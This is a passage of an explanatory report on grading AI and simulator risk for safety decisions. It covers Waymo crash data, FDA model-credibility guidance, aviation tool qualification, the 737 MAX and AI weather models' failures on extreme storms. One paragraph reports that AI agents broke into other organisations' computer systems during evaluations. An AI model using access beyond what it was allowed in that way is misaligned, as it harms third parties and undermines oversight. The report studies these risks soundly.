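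The defence is weaker for slow decisions, because closeness measures only the opportunity to correct an error, and people may not use it. An agency that relies on a simulation to approve a bridge for heavy lorries may have a year to check the result. If its engineers trust the simulation and never recheck it, the extra time does not protect the public.

A third difficulty is that one model can render, simulate and plan. Zhang and colleagues warn that thresholds set for each category are "easily gamed or outgrown". *Agentic World Modeling* describes how one deployed system could react with single-step predictions, then compare several possible futures a moment later. A company's reach can change just as quickly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reports that Anthropic previewed a hardware standard in August 2026 that would let AI agents discover and operate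 many kinds of programmable device through a common layer of drivers. With such a layer, a model that had only written reports could be running a laboratory pump the next day, with no change to the model itself.

This objection is a good one against grading models by type but much weaker against grading them by use. Zhu and Cai analyze a configured system, which includes the model, the software that gives it tools and permissions, the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. An evaluator can grade that whole system for closeness to physical action. However, the grade stops being valid when someone changes a permission, so the hospital would need to record and review such changes.

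Finally, an AI agent can do harm without a body. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during evaluations. Zhu and Cai note that a laboratory system limited to approved procedures and backed by interlocks may deserve more trust than an apparently less consequential agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords. If such an agent can reach a hospital's ventilation controls over the network, it is close to physical action, and an evaluator who traces its connections will find that out. If it steals patient records instead, no physical event follows, so closeness to physical action is not a useful measure of the risk. Cybersecurity and privacy rules have to cover that case separately.

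### Grading by hazard and context

One alternative is to start from what a system is for and what could go wrong there. Under this approach, the evacuation model would get strict treatment because it guides an emergency, however many people stand between its output and the road. Zhu and Cai reject a single ladder of autonomy because it hides the variables that most strongly determine risk. They use three dimensions instead:

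- Delegated authority runs from making a recommendation, through reversible actions that a person approves, to changing things directly.
- Temporal persistence runs from a single response to goals and duties that continue across many sessions.
- Environmental coupling runs from a simulation that someone can reset to social and physical settings where effects are hard to undo.

Closeness to action overlaps with the first and third of these but leaves out persistence. An agent that keeps its goals and passwords for months has more opportunities to do damage than one that forgets everything after each task, even if both have the same permissions.

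The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to base legal rules for AI on context, and it shows how difficult that is. Scholars cited in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) observe that a system's tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance. The tier can be assigned without measuring the probability and severity of harm in the actual setting. The categories are also hard to apply. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports a study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. An engineer could probably determine more quickly whether those systems can move a motor, but for many of them the answer would be irrelevant to the harm they might do.

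Other critics question risk tiers in general. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, challenges the claim that sorting systems by risk prevents the worst harms while leaving harmless systems free of regulation. She finds that scholars and officials do not agree on what makes regulation "risk-based". *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets that standard. The same criticism applies to the HAI principle.

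Context-based grading is useful for deciding where to begin. Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator judges how bad the harm could be, sets a threshold, and estimates probabilities only for systems above it. They argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way. The approach saves effort and avoids dismissing a catastrophe because it is unlikely, but it can miss small harms that add up. For example, a warehouse robot that bruises one worker a week might stay below the threshold for years.

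### Grading by measured outcomes

Regulators could instead ignore a system's role and look at how often it hurts people. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence that this can work. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind drivers normally report to police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Jacobs' *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

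Insurance records support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower than for the general driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These results are far more informative about risk than the fact that Waymo's software steers a car.

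Crash rates are also hard to calculate. IIHS researchers started with 736 crashes from several companies and judged that only 22% would have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. That left 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, among others. Waymo's higher count does not show that its cars were more dangerous. Only Waymo had supplied its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a meaningful crash rate for the other companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that even the direction of a trend can depend on whether incidents are adjusted for mileage. Raw counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents rose very slightly over time, while incidents per mile fell slightly, and neither change was statistically significant.

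A good safety record in one city may not carry over to another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, which probably makes them less severe. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the software drives better than an attentive person.

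Outcome data also arrive late. The invented robot arm injures someone once in 100,000 hours on average. A workshop running one arm for 2,000 hours a year would wait about 50 years for the first injury. The manufacturer with 1,000 arms would expect one within three working weeks, but only because it had already exposed 1,000 workers. Sometimes a company can see a hazard before it appears in the statistics. According to the Arizona news report *Data*, Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data contained no Waymo incident of that kind in Phoenix.

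### The cost of delay

Strict testing can do harm when it holds back a system that would prevent injuries. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, gives the classic version of this argument, using a model of US road deaths run under 500 sets of assumptions. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve as they gain experience, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run under every set of assumptions, and in the short run under most of them.

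These figures are projections, and nobody was selling such a car in 2020. The result relies on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra cautioned that a backlash after a bad crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. RAND also disclosed that her husband co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his companies influenced the work. Even so, the argument shows a gap in the closeness principle. Driverless cars are about as close to physical action as software gets, but the human drivers they would replace are just as close, and the sensible comparison is with those drivers' crash rate.

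In *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, Prainsack and Forgó similarly argue that the AI Act concentrates on risk without assessing public benefit. They say this could hinder new technology and still fail to protect people.

Mougan and colleagues suggest a way to limit the cost. Evaluators begin with cheap tests in which failure is informative, and move to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. Their example concerns AI models that find software vulnerabilities, but the idea also applies to the hospital robot. If the robot hits a simulated bed on a dry floor, the engineers can send it back without booking a corridor. If it passes, they learn less, because the simulation may be too easy, so they continue to slow trials with foam obstacles and then to full-speed trials at night. A system's closeness to physical action helps evaluators decide how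 many of these stages it must pass before anyone relies on it.

### Combining closeness with severity, scale and reversibility

Closeness to physical action is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't measure risk well by itself. It works best for comparing versions of a single application, where the people exposed and the possible injuries stay the same. For example, taking away the attendant's button puts the hospital robot's AI closer to action and makes the robot more dangerous, so evaluators can use closeness to identify the added risk before a collision happens.

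Across applications, evaluators should first ask how severe a failure could be and how many people it could affect, including through other systems that depend on the output. By that standard, the evacuation model and the shared simulator need strict testing even though neither controls a motor. Evaluators can then use closeness to action as a substitute for the unknown probability that an error gets through. How much a hospital may learn by trial and error should depend on whether the harm is reversible. If the robot takes medicines to the wrong ward and a nurse notices before anyone swallows them, she can send them back, and the engineers can use the record to correct the fault. They can't undo a broken hip, so braking has to be tested before the robot is used around patients.

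Closeness should also count for less as evidence accumulates. A new robot's grade has to rest mostly on its role and its test results. Once a system has driven 50 million miles in known conditions, its measured injury rate is a better guide, until the operator moves it to a new city or connects it to something else.

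## When is a simulation credible enough to support a safety decision?

A test simulator affects people only through the decisions based on it, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) judges simulations by those decisions. Its 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices, V&V 40, rates model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. As either rating rises, engineers need more evidence that the model is credible, meaning that trust in it is justified for a particular use.

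### Model influence and decision consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has extended this approach to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance uses both ratings from V&V 40 and illustrates them with two invented cases.

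In one example, a drug occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, so every trial participant has spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model's influence is high because the decision would rest on its output alone. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, so the overall model risk is high.

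In the other case, an AI system uses images to check the volume in every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. However, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

That rating depends on which mistakes the sample can catch, because extra evidence lowers a model's influence only for errors the evidence could expose. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from each batch. If the filling machine drifts and underfills all of them, the sample will reveal the problem even if the AI misses it. If only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, the sample has about a 2% chance of including one (1 − 0.999^20). For those vials, the AI is almost the only check, and its influence is closer to high.

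The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence of a decision without considering how they use the model. A company therefore cannot call a decision less serious because it trusts its software, but it can reduce the model's influence by collecting other evidence. Similarly, if the hospital's robot could kill a patient, letting it travel at full speed is a high-consequence decision however the engineers use their simulator. If they also test 50 real stops in the corridor, the decision depends less on the simulation.

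A simulator's influence plays roughly the same role as the MIL-STD-882E control categories for software that runs a machine. When the AI is itself the medical device, the FDA uses something closer to those categories. In a discussion paper from August 2026, it grades generative AI devices by the severity of harm and by how independently they direct or take action, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A program that gives a patient a risk score for a future heart problem ranks lower than one that tells the patient to go to the emergency room.

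The same reasoning can let weaker models contribute to a decision. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes the FDA's March 2026 draft guidance on alternatives to animal tests, which include computer models. Under the draft, a method without formal validation may still help answer a specific safety question if it suits the purpose and regulators weigh it alongside other evidence. The FDA also cautions that accepting a method in one review does not approve it for later reviews.

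### The FDA's seven steps

The 2025 draft turns these ratings into a procedure:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will do, and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Rate the model risk from its influence and the decision's consequence.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
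7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before they run the tests. This makes it harder to change the pass mark afterwards. If the hospital's engineers decide in advance that the simulated braking distance may be wrong by at most 10 centimetres, they cannot easily raise that limit to 20 after the tests.

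The plan describes the model, its training data and its tests, in more detail for riskier models. The final test must use data independent of the data used to build the model, such as data from another clinical trial or another batch of product. Companies have to justify any overlap and give confidence intervals for their performance figures. If a person will work with the model, companies should test the two together, because an accurate model's output can still mislead the person reading it. The acceptance criteria should be stricter for high-risk models, but the draft contains no numerical thresholds.

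A model that falls short at step 7 can still be useful. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, improve it with more data, or introduce controls that limit the harm. It can also change the modelling method, narrow the proposed use, or abandon that use.

None of this is binding. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called the guidance a draft in mid-2026, and Drug Discovery News lists it as "still pending finalization". No final version appears to have followed by November. The agency has relevant experience, as its drug centre handled over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. But *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left, although the acting commissioner still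 calls AI a top priority. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed on principles that include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, but companies follow them voluntarily (Jones Day, *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development*, 2026).

Medical devices have firmer guidance, but only for conventional simulators. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is final and covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A company that simulates blood flow through a heart valve with the equations of fluid dynamics can follow this final guidance. If it replaces the equations with a neural network, the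 nearest equivalent is the AI draft, which the FDA wrote for drugs and describes as possibly relevant to other medical products. The AI draft uses the concepts of question, context and risk from V&V 40, but not its technical checks, which were designed for physics-based models.

### Validating a braking model step by step

A small example makes those technical checks easier to follow. The hospital wants its robot to carry medicines across a service road to another building at up to 3 metres per second. The engineers need to know how far the robot will travel after it starts to brake. They can't test every combination of speed, load and slope, so they build a simulator.

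The engineers define the simulator's context of use. It will predict braking distance on the service road, at any speed up to 3 metres per second and any load up to the maximum. The hospital will use the predictions to decide whether the robot can always stop within 100 centimetres. The engineers need to define this context because a simulator that is wrong by 5 centimetres may be accurate enough for this decision but useless for docking the robot at a charging point.

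The engineers first check the code and the numerical error by giving the simulator a problem with a known answer. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.6, the formula v²/(2μg) gives a stopping distance of 76.5 centimetres from full speed. The simulator calculates the robot's position in small time steps and treats the robot's speed as constant during each step, so it slightly overestimates the distance. The error is 1.5 centimetres with steps of a hundredth of a second and about 0.75 centimetres with steps half as long. It halves when the step does, as it should if the code is right. The engineers keep the shorter step and allow 1 centimetre for the remaining numerical error. This check shows only that the computer solves the equation correctly, and the equation may still describe the robot poorly.

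Next they calibrate the simulator to match reality. On the dry road, the robot stops from 2 metres per second in an average of 34 centimetres, which corresponds to a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.6.

**A simulator should be compared with tests not used to calibrate it.** The engineers then predict the stops from 3 metres per second before measuring any. The simulator predicts 77 centimetres, and the measured stops average 79. If the engineers had used these faster stops to choose μ, they could have matched the 79 almost exactly, but that would have shown only that they could adjust μ to fit. The FDA demands independent test data for the same reason. AI developers confusingly use "validation" for the data with which they tune a model during development, and the FDA avoids using the word in that sense.

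**Quantify the uncertainty.** The two-centimetre difference could come from the model, but also from the computer, the inputs or the tape measure. V&V 20, an ASME standard from 2009 for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, supplies the arithmetic for separating them. The comparison error E is the simulated value S minus the measured value D:

E = S − D = 77 − 79 = −2 cm

The minus sign means that the simulator predicts too short a stop, which is the dangerous direction. The engineers compare E with the validation uncertainty:

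u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Here u_num is the numerical uncertainty, u_input is the uncertainty from inputs that are not known exactly, and u_D is the uncertainty from the measurements. The formula assumes that the three are independent. In this case, u_num is 1 centimetre. The engineers know the speed to within 0.03 metres per second and μ to within 0.01, so u_input is about 2 centimetres. They estimate that u_D, the uncertainty of the measured average, is also 2 centimetres. The combined uncertainty is √(1 + 4 + 4), or 3 centimetres.

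The error due to the model itself probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val, which is −5 to +1 centimetres. Doubling the uncertainty, for roughly 95% confidence, widens the range to −8 to +4. At the worst end of that range, the simulator understates the average stop by about 8 centimetres, and the true average from full speed is about 85. That leaves 15 centimetres for individual stops that are longer than average, and the engineers can check from the recorded stops whether that is enough.

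A model should not pass just because E is smaller than u_val, since poor measurements raise u_val and make agreement easier to reach. If the engineers had measured so carelessly that u_D was 20 centimetres, u_val would also be about 20, and a simulator that was wrong by 15 centimetres would seem to agree with the road. V&V 20 provides a way to estimate how large the model's error could be, but the user has to decide how much error the decision can tolerate.

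**Engineers should state where the model applies.** The model passes on the dry road, for the loads and speeds tested. When the road freezes in January, the simulator can still calculate a stopping distance: 4.6 metres for a μ of 0.1, or 9.2 metres for 0.05. But the engineers have not measured any stops on ice, so they have no D and cannot calculate E. The 3 centimetres of uncertainty from the dry road does not apply to ice, where friction can change with temperature and the robot may slide sideways instead of stopping in a line. The engineers can measure stops on real ice or keep the robot indoors whenever the road might freeze.

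### NASA's scale and the weakest link

NASA learned the importance of that last step when it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*. A piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch in January 2003, and engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to its heat-resistant tiles. Boeing's briefing slides put the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the 3-cubic-inch pieces in the test data. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the program had overestimated damage in earlier tests with small pieces. The foam had broken a panel on the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles, and all seven astronauts died during re-entry.

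NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the response to the Columbia accident. Like V&V 40, it ties the required effort to a simulation's influence on a decision and to the consequences of that decision. In the first edition, from 2008, engineers score a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors: verification, validation, the quality of the inputs, the uncertainty of the results, their robustness to changed assumptions, the model's history of use, how the work was managed, and the qualifications of the people who did it. A manager can use these scores to see how much evidence a team has, whereas V&V 40 helps the team plan how much to collect. Engineers must also warn the decision-maker when someone has used the simulation outside its limits.

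The scores are most useful when kept separate. A simulator with seven 4s and a 0 for validation would average 3.5, even though no one had compared it with reality. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule that avoids this problem: a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot passes a large set of simulated handling tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulator had idealised how the gripper yields under pressure and assumed perfectly regular timing. More simulated trials would not have exposed either fault, because that required measuring the real gripper and the real delays.

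The rule depends on what evidence a claim needs. The hospital can ignore a simulator's poor rendering of shadows if the simulator only calculates braking distances, but not if it also tests whether the robot's camera detects a bed. Someone has to decide what evidence is needed, and Singh and colleagues propose a framework of 15 dimensions as a checklist. They give worked examples but have not shown that reviewers who use the framework make better decisions.

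### Why a test simulator counts as a safety tool

The control categories in MIL-STD-882E describe what software does in a working system, so they can miss a simulator that runs only on an engineer's workstation. Aircraft and car makers cover such software through tool qualification, a process for showing that software used in development is reliable enough for its job. They grade a tool by whether an error in it could put a fault into the product or hide an existing one. For example, a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, could introduce a fault, while a test simulator could hide one by showing a safe stop when the real robot would hit someone.

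In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C assigns each tool a qualification level from TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5, and its companion DO-330 specifies the work for each level. The qualification level depends partly on the software level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have minor effects.

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
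|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Hide a fault, when engineers also use the tool's results to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Hide a fault, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Tools that can miss faults but not introduce them get lighter treatment because people can be hurt only if the software contains a fault and the tool misses it. The middle row applies the same idea as model influence, since the grade for critical software becomes stricter when engineers drop other checks because they trust the tool.

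The table was designed for conventional software, and its reason for the lighter grade doesn't hold for a learned planner trained and tested in the same simulator. If the simulator has too much grip, the planner may learn to brake too late, and the late braking will then look safe in testing. The simulator would then have introduced the fault and hidden it, so the two failures that justified the lighter grade would have one cause. By the table's logic, a simulator used for both training and testing belongs in the top row, because it helps produce the software that ends up in the machine. The Stanford HAI brief also describes this case as the most dangerous.

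Part 8 of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, assigns a similar grade based partly on whether engineers would detect a tool's malfunction. Engineers first decide whether the malfunction could introduce an error or fail to reveal one. If it could, they judge how likely they are to prevent or catch it. These judgments determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. If a carmaker repeats its simulated braking tests on a track and would almost certainly notice a bad prediction there, the simulator can stay at level 1. If the carmaker cancels the track tests, the simulator may move to level 3. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard highly recommends validating a level 3 tool itself or developing it to a safety standard.

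### Virtual tests in the approval of automated cars

European and UN rules for automated driving combine these ideas. A manufacturer cannot stage every dangerous traffic situation on a track, so EU Regulation 2022/1426 on approving fully automated vehicles accepts virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that its simulation is credible. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving and its Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance systems contain a very similar assessment.

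The EU assessment covers five properties of the simulation tools:

- Capability: what the tools can simulate, and the associated risks.
- Accuracy: how well they reproduce measured data.
- Correctness: whether the data and algorithms are sound.
- Usability: what training and experience the users need.
- Fitness for purpose: whether the tools suit the vehicle's operating domain and the planned tests.

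The manufacturer decides which tools need the full assessment by considering how badly people could be hurt and how much the simulated results influence the automated driving system. The regulation derives this analysis from tool qualification in ISO 26262, but the two criteria are almost the same as consequence and influence in V&V 40. The manufacturer must then validate the tools against physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty, and the approval authority examines the evidence.

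A driving simulator has many more parts to validate than the braking model, and may include separate models of the car's motion, its cameras and radar, the weather and other road users. Each model can be accurate by itself while the combination fails, for example because the simulated camera delivers images a tenth of a second sooner than the real one. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels almost 2.8 metres in that time. The manufacturer therefore has to test the whole simulator as well as its parts.

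The regulation largely lets the manufacturer and the authority set the numerical tolerances. This is sensible because simulation tools differ so much, but two authorities could accept different errors in the same simulator. Manufacturers also record ordinary traffic far more easily than near-collisions, so physical data are likely to be scarcest in the situations where virtual tests are most attractive.

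### Flight simulators and the 737 MAX

Aviation has used simulators in place of the real machine for longer than any other field. Regulators grade full flight simulators from level A to level D, the highest, and allow more training in the better ones. After training in a level D simulator, an experienced airline pilot may make their first flight in a type of aircraft new to them with passengers aboard, supervised by a training captain.

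To get a flight simulator graded, its operator compares it with data from the real aircraft in a long series of manoeuvres, each with a tolerance. The operator repeats these comparisons throughout the simulator's life. US rules, for example, require a comparison of stopping distance after landing. If the real aircraft stops in 1,000 metres on a dry runway using its wheel brakes, the simulated one must stop within 61 metres of that distance.

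The rules are more lenient for wet and icy runways, where the operator may use distances calculated by adjusting dry-runway flight tests for the lower friction. The hospital's engineers would be doing the same thing if they entered an icy μ into their simulator, but the method is easier to defend in pilot training because the simulator is used for a different purpose. A pilot practising on a simulated icy runway has to learn how the aircraft behaves and how to respond, and an error of 100 metres may not undermine that training, though it would matter a great deal to someone using the simulator to decide whether a runway was long enough.

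A simulator's high grade does not cover every manoeuvre. For decades, simulators generally had to match the aircraft only up to the start of a stall, when the wings lose lift. After a stalled airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 and killed 50 people, US regulators decided that airline pilots should practise full stalls. In 2016 they added requirements for the simulators used in that training, including level D simulators already in service.

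The Boeing 737 MAX shows two more ways a simulation can mislead. Its MCAS system automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the air. False readings from that sensor activated MCAS repeatedly in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Before the 737 MAX was certified, Boeing used a simulator to check its assumptions about how pilots would react if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that these tests reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the airline pilots had to deal with several problems at once instead of the single one the test pilots faced. A more accurate simulator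 would not have helped, because Boeing left the sensor failure out of the scenario.

In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that it had corrected the software of its 737 MAX training simulators. *The New York Times* reported that the simulators had not reproduced how hard it was at high speed to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. The crew of the second 737 MAX to crash had tried to turn that wheel and failed. When US regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, they required its pilots to train in a simulator first, with exercises that included a false sensor reading on take-off and moving the stabiliser by hand.

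## How do simulators learned from data go wrong?

A braking formula gives wrong answers if an engineer leaves out a factor or enters the wrong number. A simulator learned from data can also go wrong because developers usually train it to reproduce recordings, which it can do well while getting braking distances, collisions or rare storms wrong.

### Convincing pictures with wrong physics

Many learned simulators predict video, and only a few pixels in a video show whether a robot stops in time. Suppose a ceiling camera films the hospital lobby in greyscale frames of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at one pixel per centimetre, and the robot fills a square of 60 by 60 pixels. If the simulated robot stops 10 centimetres too late, 1,200 pixels are wrong (600 in front of it and 600 behind it), which is 0.12% of the frame.

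Training reduces a total error, often the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded pixels. If the robot is 100 shades darker than the floor, the late stop adds 1,200 × 100², or 12 million, to that sum. A floor that is 5 shades too light across half the frame adds 500,000 × 5², or 12.5 million. Correcting the floor's colour therefore improves the model's score slightly more than correcting the late stop, which could make the robot hit a bed.

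The failure varies with the simulator's design. Zhang and colleagues observe that video generators with no lasting record of the scene may lose consistency over time, while systems built on explicit 3D geometry preserve the shapes of objects better but can still get wrong how the scene changes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates scenes a user can explore, kept them coherent for only a few minutes at its release in 2025. An evaluator could catch a loss of consistency by turning the camera away from a bed and back to see whether it has changed, but this test would not reveal a wrong braking distance.

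### Predicting what usually follows

A simulator can predict the usual course of events correctly and still be wrong about what an action would cause. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, a survey and position paper published in June, distinguish two probabilities. Let h be the history so far, o the observations over the next few steps, and a the actions taken during those steps:

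- P(o | h) is the probability of observing o after history h, if the system goes on acting as it did in the recordings.
- P(o | h, do(a)) is the probability of observing o after history h if someone makes the system take actions a, whatever it would otherwise have done.

The do-operator comes from the mathematics of causation. It marks an action that someone sets from outside, rather than one that an observer sees happen.

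Suppose the hospital trains its simulator on film of porters pushing carts past a side room 1,000 times. In 100 of those, a bed was about to roll out, but the porters saw it in a mirror outside the camera's view, so they slowed down and let it pass. They went by at full speed the other 900 times, and no cart ever hit a bed. The simulator can correctly learn that carts approaching this door almost never collide with anything. But a planner that has no mirror and always drives past at full speed could meet a bed one time in ten.

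Labelling each recording with the cart's speed does not solve the problem. Every full-speed pass in the data happened when no bed was coming, so the simulator may learn that driving fast keeps beds inside the room. A planner trained in it would learn to speed up at the door. The engineers can prevent this by choosing speeds at random and rolling out a foam bed on some runs.

### Errors that accumulate

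A learned simulator typically looks ten seconds ahead by predicting a fraction of a second at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Any error in one prediction therefore carries over into the next. If the simulator takes ten steps a second and an initial error of 1 millimetre grows by 5% at each step, the error reaches about 13 centimetres after ten seconds (1.05^100 ≈ 131). The predicted scenes can also become unlike anything in the training data, which makes later predictions even less reliable.

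An open-loop test can hide this problem because the evaluator gives the simulator a real history and compares its prediction with the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner acts on the simulator's own output, and the simulator has to continue from there. Yu and colleagues report that many world models perform well in open-loop tests but much worse in closed-loop tests. *World Reasoning Arena* (PAN Team, 2026) reports that errors built up over long sequences in every model tested.

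A test should last as long as the task, but it also has to measure the errors that matter to the task. A flickering poster on the corridor wall could make thousands of pixels wrong without affecting a delivery, whereas the 13 centimetres might determine whether the robot hits someone.

### Storms missing from the training data

Recordings contain few disasters, so a learned simulator often has the least data about the events that matter most for safety. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can predict how a violent storm behaves after learning from weaker ones. The paper uses "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data.

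They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts global weather in six-hour steps, and prepared five versions of its training data for 1979 to 2015:

- Full: all the data.
- No strong cyclones: every sample with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals removed, which takes out roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data.
- Random: a quarter of the data removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept.
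- No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific.
- No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained 25 models, five on each version. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that they treated as Category 5 because their pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

The models trained on the full and random sets forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to make them somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. Their storms stopped strengthening near the limit of the training data, and the pressure in the typical forecast barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast started from a storm that was already strong, these models predicted that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

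The random set rules out the simplest explanation, that the models failed for lack of data. Ordinary tests would have missed the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones.

However, models trained without strong storms from one ocean could still forecast some there, apparently by learning from storms in other oceans. In the Western Pacific, they matched the fully trained models on 3 of 13 storms. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in this way, even though their pressure was just as low. Sun and colleagues think this is because different physical processes drive those storms.

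The models also got some of the physics wrong. Within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, wind and pressure did not balance as they do in real cyclones. Even the models trained on all the data had this error, so a fairly good forecast of a storm's strength did not show that the model had learned the physics behind it.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, but call the wider implications speculative.

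A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), supports their explanation of the exception. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, and a third, FuXi, predicted less than 33. The training data included similar storms with at least as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers conclude that the models learned from those. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

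Several studies published in October 2026 are more favourable to AI. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with the physics-based ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together give a range of possible outcomes. Over land in 2022, the AI systems scored better on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. Their advantage grew as heat records were broken by wider margins, but shrank as wind records were. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about heat and confirmed it with measurements from weather stations.

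These researchers argue that earlier tests were unfair to AI models that issue a single forecast, because such a model learns to predict something close to an average. Suppose each day's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. The best single forecast is the average, 39. An evaluator who looks only at the days that reached 42 will find that forecast three degrees too low every time, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

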